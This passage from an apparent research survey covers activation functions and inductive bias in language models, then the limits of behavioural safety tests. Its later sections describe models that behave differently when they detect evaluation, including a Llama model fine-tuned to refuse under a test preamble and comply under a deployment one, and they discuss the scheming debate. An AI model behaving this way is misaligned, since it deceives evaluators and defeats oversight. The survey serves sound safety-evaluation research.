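where $\tau$ is a task drawn at random. The network takes one gradient step on a few examples from the task, and the method scores it on other examples from the same task. Each weight has its own learned step size, which can also be negative. The procedure resembles Teney and colleagues' two-loop search, but it adjusts the starting weights instead of the activation function.

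Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 models to compare MLPs, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers, with 16 combinations of depth and width for each. For every architecture, they selected the best combination on validation tasks and continued training it, and they repeated this with ten random seeds. They also trained the selected designs in the usual way, from random weights.

In one task, the networks learned concepts such as "red and striped" from a few labelled objects. The 16 possible objects varied in colour, shape, size and pattern. Convolutional networks received each object as a picture, while the other networks received it either as a picture or as four bits. The table gives the lowest and highest average accuracy among the seven combinations of architecture and input format.

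| Labelled examples | 200 steps from random weights | One step from meta-learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.5% to 73.4% | 82.3% to 85.8% |
| 10 | 77.5% to 85.9% | 93.5% to 94.7% |
| 15 | 85.9% to 90.8% | 95.5% to 96.5% |

With ten examples, the gap between the best and worst combinations fell from 8.4 percentage points to 1.2. High accuracy leaves less room for differences, which may account for part of the reduction. Networks with the same average accuracy may still have made different mistakes or used different internal methods.

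The differences were more persistent in modular arithmetic, where the networks had to infer a function such as "the remainder after division by 7" from noisy examples. They were meta-trained on odd divisors and then tested on even ones. With 20 examples given as pictures, the transformer's squared error was about seven times the LSTM's on the odd divisors and nearly three times the LSTM's on the even ones.

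More examples didn't always reduce error on the even divisors. The LSTM's error rate rose from 0.87 with 20 examples to 1.30 with 100, while the transformer's fell from 2.48 to 1.41. With 100 examples, the convolutional network had the lowest error among the networks given pictures, so the best architecture depended on the amount of data as well as the task.

Architectures that did well starting from random weights also tended to benefit more from meta-learning. In a third task, recognising handwritten characters from a few examples, these architectures were less sensitive to changes in the set of tasks used for meta-training. Architecture therefore still affected how easily a network could acquire a useful bias, even where the final scores were close.

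Meta-learned weights contain information from thousands of earlier tasks, so they substitute partly for a designer's knowledge and partly for data. Bencomo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with meta-learned starting weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture needed about 20,000 with ordinary starting weights. But even with meta-learned weights, all four architectures generalised poorly on tasks far from those used in meta-training.

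## Language-model training runs: what is left of the effect at scale

Changing a language model's activation function can affect how fast the model learns, how well it predicts held-out text similar to its training data, and how it handles unfamiliar text. Studies of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, usually report only the loss on held-out text similar to the training data. This loss measures the first two effects but not the third.

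The loss here is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lowering the loss by 0.01 lowers perplexity by about 1%.

### Differences of about one per cent

Kang, Yang and Rocha Neto (2026), in *IGLU*, trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia articles with several activation functions. The test loss was 2.755 with ReLU, 2.761 with GELU and 2.767 with SiLU. They also tested their own function,

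$$x\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan(\sigma x)}{\pi}\right),$$

which is the straight line $x/2$ at $\sigma = 0$ and approaches ReLU as $\sigma$ grows. Its loss was 2.754 at $\sigma = 5$ but 2.989 at $\sigma = 0.1$, where the function bends only slightly. Making the function nearly straight therefore cost about twenty times the gap between ReLU and SiLU. The scores have no error bars, so the order of the three standard functions means little.

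*Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU in much larger models. nGPT is a transformer variant that keeps its weight vectors and hidden vectors at length 1. The models in this comparison combine attention with Mamba-2 layers, and each token uses only a fraction of the weights because it passes through only some of the feed-forward networks.

| Total weights | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Validation loss, squared ReLU | Validation loss, SwiGLU | Reduction |
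|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.21 billion | 88 billion | 1.5881 | 1.5820 | 0.38% |
| 2 billion | 0.37 billion | 140 billion | 1.4829 | 1.4734 | 0.64% |
| 4 billion | 0.61 billion | 215 billion | 1.3928 | 1.3859 | 0.49% |
| 7 billion | 0.91 billion | 310 billion | 1.3310 | 1.3224 | 0.65% |
| 14 billion | 1.74 billion | 560 billion | 1.2489 | 1.2371 | 0.94% |
| 30 billion | 3.23 billion | 1,000 billion | 1.1754 | 1.1658 | 0.82% |

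SwiGLU had the lower loss at every size, with the same number of weights and the same amount of arithmetic. Its advantage in training loss grew from 0.42% in the smallest model to 0.99% in the largest. The validation results for the largest models are harder to interpret because the dataset had only about 500 billion unique tokens, so the 30-billion-weight model was trained on most of them at least twice.

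On the reference curves that Loshchilov and Ginsburg use, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.054, so lowering the loss by 1% takes about 20% more compute. They estimate that SwiGLU speeds up pretraining by 15% to 20% overall, although it ran up to 5% slower than squared ReLU. Other design choices mattered more. Switching from a standard model to the whole nGPT recipe lowered the largest model's validation loss by 0.036, nearly four times as much as switching to SwiGLU.

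### The same loss from a very different gate

For large positive inputs, SwiGLU's gate grows in nearly a straight line. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, replaced it with a gate that rises and then falls back to zero:

$$c\,\frac{\tanh(g)}{\cosh(g)}.$$

This gate, which they call MemGLU, peaks at $g \approx 0.88$. With $c = 1$, its output at $g = 10$ is about 0.0001, while SwiGLU's gate outputs 10. The experimenters trained both versions from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order, and repeated this with three seeds.

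In models with 9 million weights, trained on 50 million tokens, the validation loss was 5.727 for SwiGLU and 5.720 for MemGLU. With 30 million weights and 500 million tokens, it was 3.554 for SwiGLU and 3.558 for MemGLU. MemGLU had the lower loss with all three seeds at the smaller size, but SwiGLU did with all three at the larger, so even a consistent result at one size may not carry over to another. The constant $c$ affected the loss more than the shape of the tail did. In the smaller models, Ge and colleagues chose $c \approx 0.60$ to match the typical size of SwiGLU's gate output, and setting $c$ to 1 lowered the loss by another 0.024.

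In the larger trained SwiGLU model, only 5% of gate inputs were above 0.88, but they produced 51% of the gate's total squared output. In MemGLU, 4% of inputs were above 0.88, and they produced 8%. Ge and colleagues then modified the gate in the trained SwiGLU models without retraining them. Holding the gate constant above 0.88 raised the larger model's loss by 0.12, and setting it to zero there raised the loss by 0.96. A model trained with the open tail therefore comes to depend on it, although a model trained without it does about as well.

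As the input moves far out in a fixed direction, a SwiGLU layer's output grows quadratically, while a MemGLU layer's output returns to zero. A 0.1% difference in held-out loss doesn't reflect how differently the two layers behave there. Normalisation may keep this from mattering in practice, and the study didn't test the models on unfamiliar text.

### Why gated layers learn faster

Shazeer had no explanation for why gated layers work better. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* by splitting the expected loss on new data into the training loss and the generalisation gap (how much worse the model does on new data than on training data). Gating could reduce either.

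They studied the training loss using the matrix of neural tangent kernel values for all pairs of training examples. As in spectral bias, each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of this matrix sets how quickly training removes one pattern of errors. With squared loss, a step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error in that pattern by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\eta$ is too large for the largest eigenvalue, the error in the corresponding pattern grows. But a learning rate small enough to prevent this may reduce the error in the pattern with the smallest eigenvalue very slowly.

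The condition number measures this imbalance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}.$$

With $\eta = 1/\lambda_{\max}$, each step multiplies the slowest-shrinking error by $1 - 1/\kappa$. Reducing that error to 1% of its starting size takes 44 steps if $\kappa = 10$ and about 460 if $\kappa = 100$.

For a wide network with one hidden layer, gating changes the kernel to approximately

$$\tilde K(x, x') \approx K(x, x')\,\frac{x \cdot x'}{d},$$

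where $d$ is the number of inputs. If the inputs are independent random numbers with variance 1, the extra factor is close to 1 when $x$ and $x'$ are the same example and usually close to 0 when they are different. Correcting one answer then disturbs the others less. Suppose two examples each have kernel value 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other. The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, so $\kappa = 3$. If the extra factor for the pair is 0.2, gating lowers their shared value to 0.1. The eigenvalues become 1.1 and 0.9, and $\kappa$ falls to 1.22.

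Lyu and colleagues' theorem for random inputs implies that gating a ReLU layer lowers the condition number by a factor proportional to $d$ when there are many more examples than inputs. The theorem covers only the kernel limit. Lyu and colleagues also computed condition numbers for a vision transformer and GPT-2, and found lower values in the gated versions.

The eigenvalues also imply that the loss curves will cross. At the same learning rate, the ungated network leads early because its top eigenvalue is larger, but the gated network reduces the slowest errors faster and overtakes it. This happened in small networks trained on random data and on MNIST, although the crossing became less pronounced at higher learning rates. An experimenter who stops such a comparison early may therefore pick the wrong design.

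Lyu and colleagues trained vision transformers, GPT-2 and MLP-Mixer (an image model that uses MLPs in place of attention). They compared the generalisation gap for gated and ungated models that had reached the same training loss. The gaps were almost the same, and a statistical test found no significant difference.

The optimiser had a much larger effect. In image models, replacing plain stochastic gradient descent with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, reduced the gap for both ReLU and its gated version. SwiGLU's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from reaching a lower training loss sooner. But this experiment compared only the size of the gap, and only on data like the training data.

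### Activation bias

ReLU never outputs a negative number, so its average output is above zero. Peng, Zheng and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Activation Functions*, call this average the activation bias, which is different from inductive bias. In their networks, the activation bias at the start of training was 0.230 for ReLU, 0.115 for GELU and 0.077 for Swish. It is zero for tanh because positive and negative outputs cancel.

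In their main experiment, two networks without attention learned to imitate a third, fixed network. One used an ordinary activation function, and the other used the same function with its average output subtracted. The ordinary network learned faster at first but ended with a higher loss than the other. This happened with ReLU, GELU, Swish and the sigmoid, even though the fixed network also used the ordinary function.

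The condition number helps explain why. Suppose the output layer takes input from $m$ uncorrelated units, each with average output $\mu$ and variance $q$. The curvature of the squared loss is $q$ in most directions but $q + m\mu^2$ in the direction that changes all the weights equally. For 200 ReLU units with $\mu = 0.230$ and $q = 0.114$, the condition number, which is the ratio of the larger curvature to the smaller, is about 94. Subtracting each unit's average output reduces it to 1. The steep direction allows fast early progress, but it also limits the learning rate for every other direction.

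This may be connected to the benefit of gating. A gated layer multiplies the activation function's output by the output of a linear map, which is about equally likely to be positive or negative at the start of training, so the average across the layer's units is already near zero. Neither study tested this connection.

In larger models, Peng and colleagues subtracted each layer's current average output throughout training. This lowered GPT-2 Small's loss by about 0.01. The ordinary version had no early lead this time, possibly because GPT-2 starts from small weights. The subtraction also improved OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights.

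In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, by contrast, subtracting the average raised the training loss but lowered the test loss and raised test accuracy. The change improved generalisation and not just the speed of learning, at least for test images similar to the training images, so Lyu and colleagues' finding about gating doesn't extend to every change in the activation function.

### The case that data dominate

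In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) argue that the training data largely determine how well a language model generalises. They analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints, saved copies of models at different points in training. For each design, they plotted the loss on one dataset against the loss on another. Changing the training data shifted these curves substantially. Replacing the Llama transformer with Mamba, a state-space model, barely moved them. Model size, context length and the optimiser settings they tested had almost no effect.

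The table compares models with about 420 million weights after about 8 billion training tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, C4 is a broader collection of web text, and The Pile is a varied mixture of sources. The last column is the average loss on the correct answers to five sets of test questions.

| Training data | Model | Loss on the same collection | Loss on The Pile | Loss on test questions |
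|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 4.02 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.89 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 4.13 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 4.05 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4.68 |

Changing the data moved Mamba's loss on the questions by up to 0.87, compared with at most 0.16 for changing the architecture. Data may also matter more as datasets grow, because a large, varied body of text contains many combinations that a small one lacks, like the red square in the picture task. Fewer rules fit all of the text, so the architecture or activation function would have less influence on which one the network learns.

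But the table also shows differences between models with matching losses. The two models trained on FineWeb-Edu tied on that collection, yet Llama did better on The Pile and Mamba did better on the questions. A slightly smaller pair trained on the same data showed the same pattern. These differences are small compared with the effect of data, but more than ten times as large as the gaps between SwiGLU and squared ReLU. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether models with similar losses behave similarly.

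### A controlled test on unfamiliar text

Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026), in *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, tested unfamiliar text more directly. They changed the function that turns attention scores into weights, not the activation function in the feed-forward networks. Softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so positions compete for attention. Their alternative was a sigmoid that sets each weight separately,

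$$w_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} - \ln t\right),$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens the model can attend to at that point.

The experimenters trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Both versions had the same starting values, data order, training settings and number of weights, and each run was repeated with five seeds. They then measured perplexity on 15 other kinds of text without further training. The table gives some of the averages.

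| Text | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out OpenWebText | 21.3 | 21.8 |
| News | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| Tweets | 133.7 | 152.9 |
| Python code | 14.4 | 11.7 |
| Biomedical papers | 64.3 | 47.2 |
| Scientific preprints | 105.0 | 76.9 |

The sigmoid model was 2.5% worse on held-out web text but 27% better on scientific preprints. Preprint scores varied by only two or three points between seeds, so chance doesn't explain the 27% gap. A developer choosing by validation loss would have picked the model that did much worse on scientific text.

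Kang and colleagues suggest that softmax suits short, informal text, where a few tokens matter most, and that the sigmoid suits long technical documents, where relevant information is more spread out. They offered this explanation after the results. It doesn't fit all of them, because the sigmoid model also did better on a set of short school maths problems.

They also trained mixed models, including one with nine softmax heads and three sigmoid heads (heads are the attention units that work in parallel in each layer). This model matched the pure softmax model on OpenWebText, with a perplexity of 21.3. On the preprints, its perplexity was 100.8, only slightly better than the softmax model's 105.0. The large difference appeared only between two models whose validation losses already differed a little.

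The experiment used one model size and one training collection, and it measured how well the models predict text, not what they write or decide. But it tested them on unfamiliar text while holding training data and steps fixed, which none of the pretraining comparisons of feed-forward activation functions above does as clearly. Loshchilov and Ginsburg come closest, because their validation text differs in make-up from their training text, but they report only one average loss for it.

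### What an average loss can hide

A drastic change in behaviour may hardly change the average loss if it affects few tokens. Suppose two models differ on only one token in 10,000, and one gives that token probability 0.9 while the other gives it 0.01. The loss on that token differs by $\ln 90$, or 4.5, but the average loss differs by just 0.00045. In Kang and colleagues' softmax models, validation loss varied more than that between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0007. Conversely, a loss difference of 0.01 could come from tiny changes in probability on many tokens, without any change in the model's most likely answer.

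The evidence suggests that data and scale affect average prediction much more than the choice among common activation functions does. The loss is too coarse to show whether this also holds for rare or unfamiliar inputs. Experimenters could test this directly by training SwiGLU and squared ReLU models on the same data to the same loss, with several seeds for each. They could then compare the models on sentences for which two rules that both fit the training data give different answers, as McCoy and colleagues did with English questions.

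## What behavioural safety tests can and cannot tell apart

Developers judge a language model's safety by behavioural evaluations rather than by its average loss. These evaluations test only the model's outputs on chosen inputs. If a new architecture or activation function changed what a model does in rare or unfamiliar situations, an evaluation would reveal the change only if it included enough inputs of that kind.

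### What an evaluation samples

A typical safety evaluation combines several kinds of test. Refusal benchmarks measure how often the model complies with harmful requests. Jailbreak tests disguise such requests, for example as role-play or encoded text, and over-refusal tests check that the model still answers harmless questions. Honesty benchmarks use questions that many people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, and bias benchmarks check whether the model prefers completions that match a stereotype. In agentic tests, the model carries out tasks with tools such as email, and some tests hide an attacker's instructions in the text a tool returns. In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make the model fail, often adapting their attempts to its replies.

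The fixed test sets are small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reports that two widely used refusal benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain 520 and 400 prompts. Their prompts are also unlike ordinary user queries. On a measure based on shared words, they had a similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. Some of this difference is intended, because attackers don't write like ordinary users. It is unclear whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare them with.

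### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. Such models can still behave differently elsewhere. Models can also fail on new data for other reasons. A classifier of skin lesions, for example, may rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious ones. Because the marks help on the training source, every well-trained copy should learn this same flaw, whereas underspecification should lead to different flaws in different copies.

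D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by training many copies of a model, changing only the random seed. They then compared the copies on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one particular weakness. For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

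| Test images | ResNet-50 | Spread | BiT | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The spread in accuracy across copies of ResNet-50 was about twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted images.

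In the best-known example, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final classifier and the order of the training examples. On the ordinary test they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93.1% of the questions.

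One shortcut in this task is to answer yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. The stress test included pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, separate the two rules in the same way as the red square. Accuracy on them ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies, where guessing would give 50%. On pairs that reuse words but where the shortcut gives the right answer, every copy scored at least 93%.

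Part of the spread between runs in such studies is noise, because every test set is finite. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of a small BERT model on a different task. The measured error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation of the true error rate was 0.21. For a larger BERT model, nearly all of the spread was real (2.08 of 2.24 points). Noise on this scale can't produce a range from 0% to 66%. According to later work cited in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that used grammar and the copies that used the shortcut also lie in separate basins, which are low-loss regions of weight space with higher loss between them.

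Most of these experiments varied only the seed. Varying the architecture too can only add to the set of models that pass the ordinary test, so it can't narrow the range of behaviour in that set. A particular architecture could still vary less between seeds, and McCoy and colleagues suggest stronger inductive biases as one remedy. In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues varied both, training 15 recurrent networks to predict kidney injury from hospital records, with five seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit. The networks scored similarly on the ordinary test, between 34.6 and 36.6. When the experimenters shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that weren't relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and spread out. Two networks with the same type of unit also reacted quite differently, so the unit type can't explain all of the spread.

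Variation between seeds also makes it harder to compare designs. On StereoSet, a benchmark of social stereotypes, five copies of BERT that differed only in seed had overall scores up to 3.35 points apart. That range was wider than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data. One run per design is not enough to tell whether the architecture caused a difference that small.

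### The indistinguishability argument

More tests would catch more of these differences, but they can't catch all of them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, sets this out as a theorem. Suppose an evaluator sends messages $o_1, o_2, \dots$ and a model $\theta$ answers with $a_1, a_2, \dots$, possibly reacting to a cue $z$ that hints at whether it is being tested. In an evaluation $E$, a conversation $h$ has probability

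$$P_\theta(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid E)\; q_1 r_1\, q_2 r_2 \cdots$$

$q_i$ is the probability that the evaluator sends $o_i$ at that point in the conversation, and $r_i$ is the probability that the model, given the cue $z$, then answers $a_i$. If two models have the same answer probabilities in every conversation the evaluation can reach, every factor in the formula is the same for both, so their results have the same distribution. No way of scoring the results can then distinguish the models, even if they behave very differently in other conversations.

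The theorem assumes that an evaluation covers only finitely many conversations, that some models can react to cues about being tested, and that two models exist which agree throughout the test and differ outside it. The first premise is true of any real test. The proof doesn't need the second, because testing on red circles and blue squares also can't separate two models that ignore all such cues and differ only on red squares. The proof depends mainly on the third premise, which is easy to satisfy for neural networks. The single-unit networks in the red-square example satisfied it, and the recurrent networks that differed only for signals stronger than any in training did so at least approximately.

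The theorem rules out certainty based on test results alone, but the existence of such a pair doesn't make training likely to produce the worse member. Santos-Grueiro says the argument applies where no inductive bias or other constraint fixes behaviour outside the test.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with two constructed examples. In the first, simulated agents cross a grid that contains lava and a bridge. Visible guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, and another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

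The second example is a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned to output a "refuse" label after a fixed preamble that signals evaluation and a "comply" label after another that signals deployment. It did this perfectly on new prompts, so under the evaluation preamble its output was the same as that of a model that always refuses. Santos-Grueiro deliberately built the switch into both examples, so they show that such behaviour is possible but are little evidence of how often ordinary training would lead to it.

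A further result is more encouraging for evaluators. If $V$ is the largest difference between test and deployment in the probability of any behaviour, then

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z; R)},$$

where $I(Z;R)$ measures, in units called nats, how much the model's inputs reveal about whether it is in a test or in deployment. If they reveal 0.005 nats, no behaviour can differ in probability by more than 10 percentage points. Making tests resemble real use therefore limits how much a model can change its behaviour between them. But serious failures may be rare. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 1 in 10,000 would require a leak below 0.000000005 nats, which would be very hard to verify.

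### What a clean result proves

Even if the test inputs come from exactly the same source as real ones, rare failures are easy to miss. If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model does not fail on any of $n$ test inputs, its failure rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the limit is 0.57%, or one failure in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass such a test 59% of the time.

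Kaur calculates how many prompts a test needs for a clean result to support stronger claims. The first row of the table gives the number of prompts that keeps the chance of a clean result below 5% if the true failure rate is the one heading the column. The other rows compare that rate with a rate half as high, and give the number of clean prompts needed to multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by 10 or 100.

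| Standard of evidence | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% chance of a false pass | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Existing benchmarks are large enough to detect failures that happen about once in 100 prompts, but far too small to detect failures that happen once in 10,000. These rarer failures may matter most if a single failure can be catastrophic.

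Finding out whether one design is safer than another takes even more data. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to Kaur. With AdvBench, the chance is only 23%. Changing the activation function could therefore double a failure rate this low, and tests on a standard benchmark would usually not reveal it.

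These calculations assume independent prompts, but benchmark authors often write many variations on one template. If prompts come in groups of 25 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Published results don't always include enough detail to correct for this. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. The company sampled five responses per prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, which users would need because they receive single responses.

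Skilled red-teaming can be much more efficient than a passive benchmark. Suppose a team's attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine, because the attack fails against 90% of safe models and only 10% of unsafe ones. Kaur calculates that a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000. But the attack success rates here are made up. To measure real ones, a team has to try its attack on models already known to be safe or unsafe, which few developers report doing. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

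The $3/n$ limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose a model fails on every request written in a certain style, and that style makes up 1 in 10,000 test prompts but 1 in 5 real ones. A test of 520 prompts would show no failures 95% of the time. More prompts from the same source would eventually reveal the failure, but the measured rate would still be far below the 20% seen in real use.

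### When whole datasets are left out

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how large the effect of a new data source can be on safety filters. Fomin trained linear probes on a language model's internal activity to recognise malicious prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. The data consisted of 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets.

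The usual score for such a classifier is the AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.997. Fomin then left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the others, and tested on the missing one. The AUC across all these tests was 0.912. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order had risen from 0.3% to 8.8%. (The first figure comes from only six of the datasets, but cross-validation, in which each prompt takes a turn in the test set, gave 0.996.)

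The likely reason is that a classifier can do well by recognising where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so knowing the source is enough to label their prompts correctly. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activity with 89% accuracy. This is only part of the explanation, because accuracy also fell on some datasets that mix both kinds of prompt, in one case from 94.5% to 69.1%. Removing 14 internal features that seemed tied to particular datasets barely changed the results, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

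Fomin repeated the experiment with activity from other language models.

| Source of the activity | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with whole datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The ordinary scores are almost identical, with the smallest model's filter slightly above Llama's. The filters could differ much more on a single dataset. When InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs, was left out of training, the filter based on Llama caught 98.9% of its attacks and the filter based on the smallest Qwen model caught none. These models differ in size and training data as well as architecture, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the difference.

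### Arguing from inductive bias

If tests can't settle how a model behaves outside them, knowing what training tends to produce might help. AI safety writers have used arguments about what training produces on both sides of a debate about scheming, which means behaving well during training in order to gain power later.

Joe Carlsmith sets out a counting argument for expecting scheming in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to perform well now. More schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing, in which scheming deserves substantial weight just because there seem to be many ways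 to end up with a schemer.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Its example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible sums, and almost all functions that fit the 992 examples get nearly all the others wrong. Networks trained on this task generalise anyway, so training must be much more likely to produce some of the fitting functions than others. This is a good objection to treating all functions as equally likely, an assumption that also underlies the no-free-lunch theorem.

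It doesn't refute a count that gives likelier functions more weight. In comments on the essay, Evan Hubinger and others argued for a corrected count of this kind, in which simple functions count for more because more parameter settings produce them. Suppose, for illustration, that one helpful goal has probability $2^{-12}$ and each of 1,000 scheming goals has probability $2^{-20}$. Scheming is then about four times as likely as helpfulness. If scheming also requires extra machinery that makes each of those goals $2^{10}$ times less likely, helpfulness becomes about 260 times as likely as scheming. The conclusion depends on the real probabilities, which nobody knows.

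Belrose and Pope also argue that inductive bias favours safety. They assume that networks are biased towards low-frequency functions. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it is no longer being tested, which would be a high-frequency function, so training should be less likely to produce it. Partly for this reason, they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

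The premise is well supported for ReLU networks, but the preference weakens or disappears with some activation functions and weight sizes. A safety argument based on this premise would have to be checked for each network design.

A preference for simple functions can also produce bad behaviour without any sudden change. The word-overlap rule that some copies of BERT learned is simpler than English grammar, but wrong. A commenter on the essay describes a video-game agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end in training. Moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the behaviour, which gives some reason for optimism, since a huge number of strange rules would still have fitted the data.

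The most serious difficulty is that a function's frequency depends on how the input is represented, as it did when a network had to recognise even numbers from a single number or from binary digits. Over the raw text of a prompt, "behave well only in tests" might be a complicated function, because changing a few words can turn a test into a real request. But if a network has already learned a feature $c$ that is 1 when the text looks like a test and 0 otherwise, the same behaviour is a linear function of $c$, which is about as simple as a function can be. A language model could well learn such a feature during pretraining, because its training text contains many descriptions of tests.

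Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that any preference among functions counts as a preference for simplicity in a suitable description language. They propose measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has. By that standard, a rule about tests adds little complexity for a model that already has the concept of a test. But they derive their results for an idealised learner that no computer can implement, and the results don't show which concepts gradient descent will use.

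Santos-Grueiro's fine-tuned Llama model learned to switch its behaviour completely on a cue within about 300 to 600 training steps. This is a little evidence that a pretrained network can easily learn this kind of switch when the training data call for it. But there is also a little evidence that the switch depended on the wording of the preambles rather than the idea of a test. When Santos-Grueiro paraphrased the preambles, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of cases and usually gave no valid label at all. The valid labels it did give were almost always "refuse", whichever mode the preamble described. Training had used a single fixed preamble for each mode, so a switch based on either the wording or the idea would have fitted the data. Varying the wording during training would test whether the network can learn to switch on the idea instead.

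## Safety tests and internal checks tried across architectures

No published study seems to have changed only the activation function or architecture of a language model and then run a standard set of safety tests on both versions. We therefore do not know whether such tests would detect the effects of either choice. The closest evidence comes from models that differ in several ways at once and from studies of models' internal activity.

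### A nearly matched pair

Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, two open language models from the Allen Institute for AI with about 7 billion weights each, come closest to a fair comparison. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer with a fixed-size state. They kept most other settings, but the hybrid's later training stages used slightly different data, a larger batch size and a different treatment of positions in long texts. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens.

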